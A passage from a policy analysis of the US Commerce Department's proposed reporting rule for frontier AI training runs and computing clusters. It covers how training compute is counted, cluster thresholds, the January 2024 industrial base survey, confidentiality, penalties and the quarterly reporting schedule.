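and it must notify BIS. The threshold falls at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Users would probably struggle to tell the two models apart.

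The first model is only 4% below the threshold, so the counting method matters. The most detailed public method in 2024 came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* recommends accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which is enough to put this model on either side of the threshold.

Recomputation makes a bigger difference. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8 and the first model's total to 1.28 × 10^26. The Forum would leave out this extra work because it does not make the model more capable. BIS's text refers to a run "using" more than 10^26 operations, which seems to include the recomputation.

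The Forum also accepts a quick estimate that multiplies the number of days the chips ran by their peak speed. Chips rarely reach that speed, so the estimate is usually too high. At 40% utilization, it would put a run of 4 × 10^25 operations at 10^26. The estimate is good enough for deciding which runs need a closer look, but a company that relied on it would sometimes report runs well below the threshold.

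Two trade associations asked BIS to settle the method. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for consistent guidance that drew on the Forum's principles. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) similarly asked BIS to use those principles when deciding which models to cover.

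BIS would have had reason to be careful, because the Forum's members were among the companies that would report. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the Forum as representing industry interests. The paper's first proposed principle is that developers count all the compute a project uses, whereas the Forum would exclude discarded versions of a model. The better approach depends on what the government wants to know. The Forum's count is closer to what went into the finished model, while the full count better shows how much a company is investing in research.

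### Reinforcement learning and later runs

BIS defines training as "any process" by which a model learns from data. This also covers the newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts many problems, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts its weights to favor what worked.

Much of the computing in this process goes into generating the attempts. By the rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. Leaving out the attempts would therefore reduce the count by a quarter, or more if the developer generates attempts that it never uses for learning. BIS's phrase "any process" probably includes generating the attempts, since the model cannot learn without them.

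It is less clear how BIS would have treated computing by *other* models. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, or train a separate "reward model" to score the second model's attempts. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, says that Biden's order added up the compute for initial training ("pre-training") and later refinement ("post-training") but did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating that data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. CCIA complained that "training" and "training run" were unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report.

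The wording also leaves some doubt about whether to add runs together. Biden's order applied its threshold to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a total across all of the model's training. BIS's proposed rule applied its threshold to "any AI model training run". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the base run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the developer could argue that it had conducted two runs, each too small to report.

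BIS could reply that it had defined "training" and "training run" as the same thing, so the whole process of making a model counts as one run. That reading would be sensible for a single developer, which could otherwise avoid reporting by dividing its work. But it would work badly when a different company does the later training. A small firm that downloads a 10^26-operation model and refines it for a few hours would exceed the threshold, though it had used almost no compute itself. The better rule, which BIS could have stated in one sentence, is to add up the runs that one company and its affiliates conduct on the same model.

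### What BIS changed for clusters

For computing clusters, the order set interim conditions until Commerce defined its own. BIS changed several of them in its proposal.

| Condition | The order's interim definition | BIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No such limit |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
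| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out the higher networking speed, which narrows the reporting duty by excluding clusters with slower connections. BIS also removed the words about a single data center, which widens the duty. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100 chips in each of two neighboring data centers, joined by a fast enough link. Neither site is large enough on its own by the calculation below, so the order's definition would not cover them. Under BIS's definition, they could form one cluster of 120,000 chips. The machines only have to be "transitively connected", meaning one can reach another through a third. A company might still argue that a link between buildings is not "data center networking", a phrase BIS kept in the regulation but left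 out of its introduction.

The last change in the table could affect how often companies must report, because a company may possess a cluster for years but comes into possession of it only once. BIS may have intended to require only one report per cluster, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was unsure and asked whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

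An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, meaning that it stores each number in 16 binary digits. The cluster threshold is therefore

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips.

At 40% utilization, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold for a reportable run, in about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together fairly well. A company with half as many chips would need about two months, and would have to report the run but not the cluster. A company that used 100,000 chips only to answer customers' questions would still have to report the cluster, because the threshold is based on what the machines could do.

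BIS added "without sparsity" to exclude the speed gained from a feature that lets some chips skip calculations involving zeros. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed. On the H100 it is double the ordinary speed, so a company that used the advertised figure would reach the threshold with 50,000 chips.

The number format also changes how many chips are needed to reach the threshold, and BIS did not address it. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 chips would reach it. Neither the order nor the proposal specifies a format. Both refer to "integer or floating-point operations", and the order's definitions of those terms do not include a number of bits.

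"Theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format the hardware offers. "For AI training" limits the choice to formats usable for training, but the Frontier Model Forum's brief lists 8-bit floating-point arithmetic among these, so the lower chip count seems right on the wording alone. A company could argue for 16-bit arithmetic because it trained its own models that way, but the test concerns the cluster's capacity. A company with 70,000 H100s would have to report if the threshold were measured in 8-bit arithmetic, but not if it were measured in 16-bit.

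BIS could have used the measure in its own export controls on chips, which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 gets about the same score on that measure for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The problem is less serious for training runs, because companies count the operations they perform. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. But a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can still reach 10^26 operations in as little as half the time on the same chips.

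### How many companies would have reported

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, citing Epoch AI's April 2024 *Tracking large-scale AI models* for the point that virtually no model in use was large enough to count. Epoch expected this to change, calculating that the top models would pass 10^26 operations during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year.

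Publicly known models took slightly longer to cross the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first, and xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Because companies train models before releasing them and BIS wanted to hear about plans six months ahead, xAI would probably have had to report on Grok-3 if the rule had been in force in autumn 2024.

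These are some of Epoch's estimates from mid-2025:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
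| o3 | OpenAI | No figure | Speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | No figure | Speculative |

Only Grok-3 is clearly above the 10^26 threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was likely. When developers publish too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 could be above the threshold if its estimate is off by that much.

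The evidence for closed models in 2026 is even thinner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, but these totals don't show the size of any single run. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest runs in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and shows continued exponential growth, but Poleg cautions that estimates for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain. If the largest runs grew 4.6-fold a year after Grok-3, the trend Epoch described in 2025, they would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 operations by August 2026, or 45 times BIS's threshold. This is only an extrapolation, which BIS's reports would have replaced with the developers' own figures.

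A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

The number of companies reporting to BIS would grow more slowly, because one company can make several of these models and some of the developers are foreign. BIS also expected to update its thresholds, as the order required, and thought this might limit the number of newcomers. Fifteen companies therefore looks like a reasonable upper estimate for 2024, but it would soon have been too low if BIS had left the thresholds alone.

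### The dispute over compute as a trigger

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank on technology policy, supported collecting data on the AI industry but thought BIS had chosen the wrong trigger. It argued that a model could use a lot of compute and pose little threat, while a smaller model with better performance could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance and revise them as AI changed. Performance thresholds would also have matched draft guidelines in which the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, recommended assessing risk by what a model can do.

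Later developments have strengthened the Center's argument. Epoch and its coauthors compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believed was GPT-4o with further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. They thought the additional training had probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The comparison is rough, because some of the improvement came from letting o1-high think longer before answering and OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related. Even so, a threshold that counts every operation equally would hardly reflect the improvement.

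In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a large one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the developer counts only the smaller model's training, distillation can produce a capable model well below the threshold. BIS would still learn of the larger model if it was large enough to report and a covered U.S. person had trained it. Developers can also improve a finished model without more training by giving it tools, such as web search.

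But BIS also wanted reports on planned models, which have no performance to measure yet. Epoch and its coauthors, despite their criticisms, note that developers roughly allocate compute before training begins, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it is comparable across organizations. A performance threshold has none of these advantages at the planning stage. A developer could forecast its model's scores, but would then decide for itself whether it had to report.

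In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify models that may be risky, then use notifications, tests and risk assessments to find out which ones are. BIS planned to use compute in much this way, since companies that crossed the threshold would only have to answer questions. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise recommended an adjustable compute threshold for the separate rules on foreign cloud customers. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have preferred thresholds based on capabilities, accepted compute as a useful proxy until better measures were ready.

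The Center's criticism is more persuasive for finished models. BIS could have kept the compute threshold for plans and added a second trigger for any model that did well enough on specified tests of dangerous capabilities. That would have covered some distilled models and some that improved sharply through reinforcement learning. But BIS would have had to choose the tests and keep them up to date, and companies that did not run them would have had nothing to report. Under either trigger, BIS would not learn how a company uses an existing model internally.

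It is also unclear whether BIS should have raised or lowered the compute threshold over time. Epoch's projections suggest raising it, to keep the number of models manageable. But *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the rule, points out that better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less hardware. BIS should therefore have raised the threshold as projects grew if it wanted to track only the largest ones, but lowered it if it wanted to hear about every model above a certain level of danger. Chaudhry proposed also tracking hardware through a registry of large clusters and their chips, using the order's original cluster definition.

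The Center also worried that contributors to open-source projects may work informally in several countries without any clear owner of the model, which would make some of BIS's questions awkward to answer. But few informal projects could have reached the threshold. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take nearly 70 million H100 chip-hours. Even at $2 per chip-hour, that would cost almost $140 million, and whoever paid for it could presumably also report to BIS.

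## Collecting the first reports by survey

BIS questioned AI developers through an industrial base survey in January 2024, before it published its thresholds that September. It and its predecessors in the Commerce Department had used such surveys since the mid-1980s.

### How an industrial base survey works

A BIS survey usually starts when another government agency wants a study of some industry, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2015) when it adopted its survey regulations, 15 CFR part 702. BIS and that agency then choose recipients likely to have relevant information. Besides firms that make the product being studied, BIS can survey those that supply, buy, distribute or research it, and even a supplier of raw materials several transactions away. It can also survey universities, charities and government bodies. For an AI survey, BIS could therefore have written to chip designers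 and outside testing firms as well as developers.

Each recipient gets a letter that explains the survey's objectives and how the answers will help the government. The questionnaire is usually electronic. Its cover page normally states the legal duty to answer, the estimated hours needed and a control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. The questionnaire then gives instructions and a glossary, followed by questions about the organization and its suppliers, customers, finances and research, and sections specific to the industry. A company official certifies the answers.

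BIS treats a vague answer as a failure to comply. If it asks for specific figures, a company cannot send a total instead. For example, a developer asked for the results of each biological weapons test could not reply that its models had generally done well. A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from answering, because the duty under the Act overrides private contracts. BIS may extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks, but the original deadline applies until BIS agrees to the extension.

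BIS may, but does not have to, exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, closed more than 12 months earlier or has been in business for less than a year. It can also excuse a company if answering would be impractical or take too much time. The exemption for young firms makes more sense for a machine shop than for an AI start-up, which can raise enough money in a year to train a very large model.

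None of this requires a new rule, because section 705 itself imposes the duty to answer. BIS had run surveys for about 30 years before it wrote part 702, and it said in 2015 that the regulations would not require anyone to supply information that the Act did not already require. This let BIS prepare and issue the AI survey in the winter of 2023–24, within 88 days of Biden's order, and it could do so again. *Title 15* of the government's online eCFR still listed part 702 in July 2026, without the AI section that BIS had proposed to add. Congress extended expiring defense production authorities that September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

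The disadvantage of a survey is that it binds only the companies that receive it, so a developer that BIS had never heard of had no duty to come forward. In 2015, BIS also described surveys as "one-time exercises", which suit a slow-changing industry better than frontier AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey on drug ingredients shows how the bureau normally treats answers. The bureau assures recipients that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. It also tells them that it regards any forecasts as speculative and will use them only for aggregate statistics. Neither assurance fits a survey of AI developers very well, because officials wanted to know about individual training runs and wanted test results partly to decide which models the defense industry could use.

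### What is known about the January 2024 survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that she said the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power. Companies would also have to provide information on their safety testing. BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, the date of the note.

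Mayer Brown did not connect the survey with the White House's 29 January announcement until September, after BIS had mentioned the survey in its proposed rule. The firm wrote, in an article republished by Mondaq as *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, that the White House "now appears" to have meant the survey. Akin Gump's reference to a "DPA survey" in January makes this almost certain.

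Officials disclosed little else.

| Question | What officials disclosed | What seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the survey? | Companies that BIS believed were developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | The best-known developers, and perhaps 15 companies or fewer |
| What did it ask? | For information that met the requirements of section 4.2(a), especially safety test results | Questions on training plans, security, model weights, red-team tests and clusters |
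| Who answered? | No names or number | At least some recipients, since BIS later referred to "companies that completed the survey" |
| What did BIS learn? | No findings in its proposed rule or press release | Enough to help it estimate how many companies exceeded its thresholds |

BIS did not explain in the Federal Register how it had identified the recipients. The 15 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House would have been an obvious starting point. BIS later estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds in September 2024, though the matching figure of 15 may be a coincidence. The estimate does not show how many companies received the survey in January, when BIS could also have sent it to companies that were only planning a large model.

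BIS also seems to have missed firms that owned large computing clusters but trained no models, though Biden's order covered them too. It sent the survey to model developers, and the White House said that "these companies" had to report their clusters. The White House still announced that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days.

FedScoop reported that the survey had "found" the information to be vital for making models safe and secure. This appears to be a misreading of a press release in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that information from the *proposed* reports "will be vital". The preceding sentence of the release mentions the January survey, but calls it a "pilot" and reports no findings. BIS cited Epoch AI's public research as evidence that its threshold was above virtually every model in use, even though it had the developers' own answers.

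Confidentiality partly explains this silence. A BIS study can normally combine the answers of many companies, but an average over a handful of AI developers might reveal what each had said. Still, the blank questionnaire and the number of recipients were BIS's own information, and it could have published both, along with the share of recipients that had answered in full. Because it did not, people had to comment on the quarterly rule without knowing how well the pilot had worked.

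### The paperwork clearance

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency generally needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and it must display a valid OMB control number on the form. If the form lacks a valid number, nobody can be penalized for not answering. This protection applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the penalties in the DPA.

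An agency that wants approval for a new set of questions normally has to invite public comments for 60 days and then for another 30. That would have used up all 90 days Biden had allowed. BIS avoided the delay because it already held an umbrella approval for its industry surveys, "National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the US Industrial Base" (control number 0694-0119). OMB still reviews each survey before BIS sends it out.

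BIS planned to use this approval for the quarterly reports too. The January survey very likely carried the same control number, because BIS conducts its industrial base surveys under that approval, though it did not say so outright in the Federal Register. The public can search OMB's database by control number for earlier surveys and their background materials, so it is a good place to start looking for the wording of the January questions.

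If BIS sent the survey to nine companies or fewer, it might not have needed approval. But OMB presumes that questions addressed to most of an industry will reach at least ten respondents. BIS would have been unwise to rely on the number of recipients, because it could have lost its power to penalize anyone if approval turned out to be required.

A company unwilling to answer might also have argued that the umbrella approval did not cover the survey. BIS described the surveys under that approval as mostly asking the usual industrial questions, with "a few non-standard questions" in some cases. Nearly every question in a survey on red-team tests and the theft of model weights would be non-standard. OMB's review of the particular survey would have been a good answer to this objection. For a permanent reporting duty, though, BIS would have done better to seek a separate approval, since it no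 longer had a 90-day deadline.

### Who may see the answers

Section 705(d) of the DPA forbids officials to publish or disclose information that the President deems confidential or that the company has asked to keep confidential. BIS deems all survey answers confidential, so companies have this protection without asking for it. An official who willfully breaks the rule can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

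The exception is broad. The President may release the information if he determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". He has delegated this decision to Commerce, which passed it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the head of BIS. If a developer reported that its model could find serious flaws in power station software, the Under Secretary might reasonably decide to warn the utilities. The developer might know better than he does how to word the warning without helping an attacker, but BIS's confidentiality rule does not require him to notify the developer first or hear its objections.

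The same protection limits what outsiders can obtain under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Agencies can withhold confidential commercial information, as well as records that another statute keeps secret. A company's survey answers should easily fit the first exemption, and section 705(d) gives BIS a strong argument for the second. A journalist would therefore have little chance of obtaining red-team results, but a much better chance of obtaining the blank questionnaire.

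It is less clear whether BIS may share the answers with other agencies. Section 705(d) forbids officials to "disclose" them but doesn't specify to whom. The historical notes in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* describe a former paragraph that may help interpret the word. Congress added it in 1953 for data that the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, had collected. The paragraph expressly barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed it in 1992 and left only the general prohibition.

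This suggests that Congress said so explicitly when it wanted to keep information within one agency, and that the general prohibition lets officials share answers inside the government. Biden's order supports this reading, since it required companies to inform "the Federal Government" and not just Commerce. BIS also conducts most of its surveys at the request of other agencies, which would have little use for them if they could never see any results. But "disclose" can easily include handing a document to another department, and unlawful disclosure carries a criminal penalty. Sharing with the Defense Department for a defense study is probably lawful. Giving the answers to antitrust investigators would be much harder to defend, because the government would be using them for a purpose unrelated to the Act.

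BIS could have settled the matter by stating in its rule which agencies would see the reports and what they could do with them. This would have partly met OpenAI's request for limits on the reports' use.

### Storing the answers

BIS acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A thief with a full set of reports could have learned where the largest clusters were, how each developer protected its model weights, and which models had shown dangerous capabilities. A foreign intelligence service could have tried to break into one government office instead of several well-defended companies.

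The proposal included no plan for storing the reports. Companies would have e-mailed their quarterly notices to BIS, then answered its detailed questions in whatever form it prescribed. Even a short notice would have revealed that a company was planning a very large training run. E-mail was an odd choice because in 2023 hackers linked to China had stolen messages from the Commerce secretary, who oversees BIS.

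Legal confidentiality does little to solve this problem. BIS's survey regulations define "confidential" by reference to section 705(d), and BIS explained in 2015 that this definition distinguishes the term from the classification of national security secrets. Officials must keep classified documents on approved networks and show them only to people with security clearances. Section 705(d) punishes officials who deliberately leak survey answers, but it sets no rules for protecting those answers from hackers.

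Among the companies that commented, Anthropic asked for secure handling. OpenAI asked for narrower questions, which would also have improved security by leaving BIS with less information for hackers to steal. BIS issued no final rule, so it did not have to choose a system.

Section 705(a) already allows officials to inspect a company's records on its own premises. So BIS could keep the size of each planned run and the location of each cluster in its own files, and send cleared staff to read the most dangerous material, such as detailed bioweapons test results, at the developer's offices. That would take more staff time and make it harder to compare companies, but the extra work seems manageable for a group of 15 companies or fewer.

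### What a company risked by refusing

If a company does not answer, BIS may subpoena it under part 702. If the company still refuses, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. BIS's authority to issue subpoenas for industry studies is open to some doubt, but section 706 of the DPA also lets the President ask a court directly for an order enforcing the Act.

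Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, and it has not changed since. The maximum for a company may be higher. A similar law on data collection, reprinted by the trade-law site CustomsMobile, sets no figure and provides for a fine "under title 18", the federal criminal code. Title 18 allows fines of up to $200,000 against an organization for an offense of this grade, and that limit generally replaces a lower one unless Congress has specifically exempted the offense. Section 705 contains no such exemption, so a prosecutor could probably ask for the larger sum.

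Neither fine would be a significant expense for a company that can afford to train a reportable model. At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 pays for 5,000 hours on an H100, which a cluster of 100,000 such chips uses in three minutes. The $200,000 fine would pay for one hour on that cluster, and the $10,000 fine, if raised tenfold as proposed, would pay for half an hour.

The $10,000 fine may even be smaller than the cost of answering. BIS's estimate for the quarterly rule comes to about 330 hours a year for each company if 15 companies report. If staff time costs more than about $30 an hour, a very low rate for the engineers and lawyers who would do the work, a year of compliance would cost more than paying the fine once.

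Prison is a more serious threat, because an executive who ordered the refusal would face it personally. But prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which is difficult if the company has a plausible legal objection to the question. The court order is probably the government's best tool, because the government can obtain it without proving a crime, and a judge can keep increasing the fines for contempt until the company complies.

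Companies that had already promised the White House they would share safety information were unlikely to refuse openly. A company is more likely to answer on time but leave out whatever it finds awkward. BIS can return an incomplete answer, but only staff who understand how developers train and test models will notice that something is missing. Lying is riskier for the company, since the general federal law against false statements carries up to five years in prison.

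## Running the quarterly cycle

A company had no duty under the January 2024 survey until BIS sent it the questions. The quarterly rule would have required the company to e-mail BIS first, by the next fixed date, if it was conducting or planning a covered training run or acquiring a large enough cluster, even if BIS had never heard of it.

Only this first step would have been automatic. The e-mail could be very short, so BIS would have had to send questions to learn any details. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes the notice as fairly general, with no standard format.

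### The deadlines

BIS proposed these deadlines in the Federal Register:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of applicable activities | Company | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Questions about the notice | BIS | None |
| Answers | Company | 30 calendar days after receiving the questions |
| Correction of an incomplete notice or answer | Company | 14 calendar days after BIS points out the gap |
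| Answers to clarifying questions | Company | 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants more time |
| Statement of no applicable activities | Company | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after the last notice |

BIS could return an answer as incomplete any number of times, with a new 14-day deadline each time.

A notice covers the six months after it, so the one due on 15 April includes everything the company plans to do until 15 October. Because notices are due every three months, BIS would hear twice about a run that a company planned more than six months ahead.

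BIS did not define "plan". A developer might put a run in next year's budget, reserve the chips some months later and then choose the start date, and it could argue that it had no plan until that final step. BIS did define "knowledge" by reference to its export control rules, where the word includes being aware that something will very probably happen, but it did not use the word in the reporting duty. If the duty had covered any run a company knew it would conduct, in that sense, it would have been harder to avoid by delaying formal approval until the day after a notice.

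### Whether companies had to report past activity

In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as their plans for the following six months. The text of the regulation is narrower and requires companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". Another clause requires a company to send a notice if it "engages in" an applicable activity. That should cover a run under way on the notice date, but it is doubtful that it covers one that has already finished.

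Readers disagreed about which period the notices cover. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, another law firm's note, describes them as covering planned activities. Chaudhry, commenting for the Future of Life Institute, thought they also covered the past quarter. BIS seems to have had the past quarter in mind, since it gave 15 April as the date for the first quarter, which ends two weeks earlier.

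The difference matters for short training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips can reach the reporting threshold in about 29 days, so a company could decide on a run on 16 April, start it on 1 May and finish it by the end of the month. On 15 July it would have no run under way and perhaps none planned, and it could argue that the regulation's wording gave it nothing to report. BIS could have prevented this by copying the five words about the past quarter from its introduction into the regulation.

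### A run that starts between notices

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has no covered run planned as of 15 April. On 20 April it decides to start a 90-day covered run on 1 June. Suppose also that BIS takes a week to respond each time it hears from Larkfield, and that Larkfield always takes all the time it is allowed.

| Date | Event | Days after the run starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Notice date; Larkfield has no run to report | 47 days before |
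| 20 April | Larkfield decides to conduct the run | 42 days before |
| 1 June | The run starts | 0 |
| 15 July | Larkfield notifies BIS | 44 |
| 22 July | BIS sends questions | 51 |
| 21 August | Larkfield's answers are due | 81 |
| 28 August | BIS returns the answers as incomplete | 88 |
| 30 August | The run ends | 90 |
| 11 September | Revised answers are due | 102 |
| 18 September | BIS asks for clarification | 109 |
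| 25 September | Clarifications are due | 116 |

Larkfield has met every deadline, yet BIS first learns of the training run when it is almost half finished. Nine days before training ends, BIS receives answers about how Larkfield is protecting the training process. It receives complete answers only after training ends. Larkfield's next notice is due on 15 October, twenty days after the clarifications.

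If Larkfield had decided on the same run by 1 March, it would have reported the run in its April notice, 47 days before training began. BIS would have sent its questions on 22 April and received answers by 22 May, ten days before the start of training. Officials could then have asked about a weakness in Larkfield's security while there was still time to fix it, although they could not have made Larkfield delay the run.

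Consecutive notice dates are never more than 92 days apart, so a company that settles its plans at least 92 days before a run will always notify BIS by the day the run starts. For BIS to also have the company's answers by then, the company must settle its plans about 129 days ahead, allowing a week for BIS to send questions and 30 days for the reply. How well the schedule worked would have depended on how far ahead developers plan, which BIS did not discuss.

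*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that sharing information before a frontier run can help people prepare and can improve risk assessment and management. It also suggests giving trusted bodies, such as the developer's home government, details unsuitable for the public. BIS's schedule would have provided this advance warning for runs that companies planned well ahead, but much less of it for runs they decided on quickly, perhaps because a rival had just released a better model.

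### Leaving the cycle

A company that stops conducting and planning covered activities must still e-mail BIS each quarter to confirm that it has none. After seven such statements in a row it can stop, until it has something to report again. If Larkfield's last notice of an activity is dated 15 July 2025, its statements are due as follows:

| Statement | Due date |
|---|---|
| First | 15 October 2025 |
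| Second | 15 January 2026 |
| Third | 15 April 2026 |
| Fourth | 15 July 2026 |
| Fifth | 15 October 2026 |
| Sixth | 15 January 2027 |
| Seventh | 15 April 2027 |

Leaving the quarterly reporting cycle takes seven quarters, or 21 months. If Larkfield plans a new run in December 2026, it must notify BIS in January 2027, and the seven-quarter count starts again after that.

These statements would have taken companies almost no effort and made it harder for them to drop out of the program unnoticed. But under the regulation a company confirms only that it has no applicable activities, which are covered runs and new clusters and do not include testing a finished model. Suppose Larkfield finishes its run on 30 August, plans no others, and discovers in November that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. In January it could truthfully send BIS a statement of no activity that left out the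 discovery. BIS could still have asked about the discovery in a separate survey, but it would have needed a reason to ask.

In its introduction, BIS instead described the seven statements as confirmations that the company has "no additions, updates, or changes" to its last report. Larkfield could not have confirmed that in January without mentioning the pathogen test. The introduction also has the better rule for companies that remain in the program, because it lets those with nothing new send a simple message saying so. The regulation doesn't include that option. CCIA (2024) asked for one like it, proposing that a company that had already reported a model or cluster could just affirm that it was still operating.

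### How much work the reports would take

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year "across all new respondents" comes to about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours per quarter. That is about two weeks of one employee's time every quarter for a notice, a full set of answers, and any corrections and clarifications.

The trade associations thought this was far too low. CCIA wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, reported that in its members' experience quarterly reports at this level take considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and reached the same conclusion. It said a company would have to bring together the people who manage its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing power, and provide legal support to the others. Split evenly, 83 hours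 would give each of those five groups about 17 hours, or roughly two working days. That seems very short for a red team that has to describe every relevant test and what the company did about the results.

None of the three associations offered its own figure, so their comments indicate that the estimate was probably too low, but not by how much. The Chamber also misread the estimate slightly, calling 333 hours the maximum for each company. If the total is right, 333 hours is the lowest possible average, because it assumes 15 companies, the top of BIS's range. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. BIS also did not explain what it meant by "new" respondents. It may have excluded the companies that had answered the January survey, which would only have had to report changes.

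The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the rule, calls the cost of reporting minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters. This can be true even if the trade associations are right about the hours. If BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten and staff time costs $200 an hour, a company would spend about $670,000 a year on reporting. The chips for one training run at the threshold would cost almost $140 million, about 200 times as much.

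SIIA worried most about start-ups. A start-up that can pay for such a run can also pay for the reports, but it may have too few people qualified to write them. If only four people in a small company understand its safety tests, they will have to spend time on the reports every quarter.

The reports would also have created work for BIS. Fifteen companies would have sent 60 notices and up to 60 sets of answers a year, and BIS would have had to return some of the answers and read them again. CCIA warned that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the information less valuable. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule but thought BIS would need sufficient resources for the reports to achieve their purpose.

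### How often companies should report

BIS chose the quarterly schedule to get timely information while giving companies fixed dates to plan around, and it invited other suggestions. CCIA and SIIA proposed reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. The Chamber wanted annual reports. Anthropic, which would probably have had to report, had asked for reports twice a year.

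The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, found the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" and seems to have regarded six months as the longest acceptable interval (MIRI 2024). Its position was therefore closer to that of the trade associations than one might expect.

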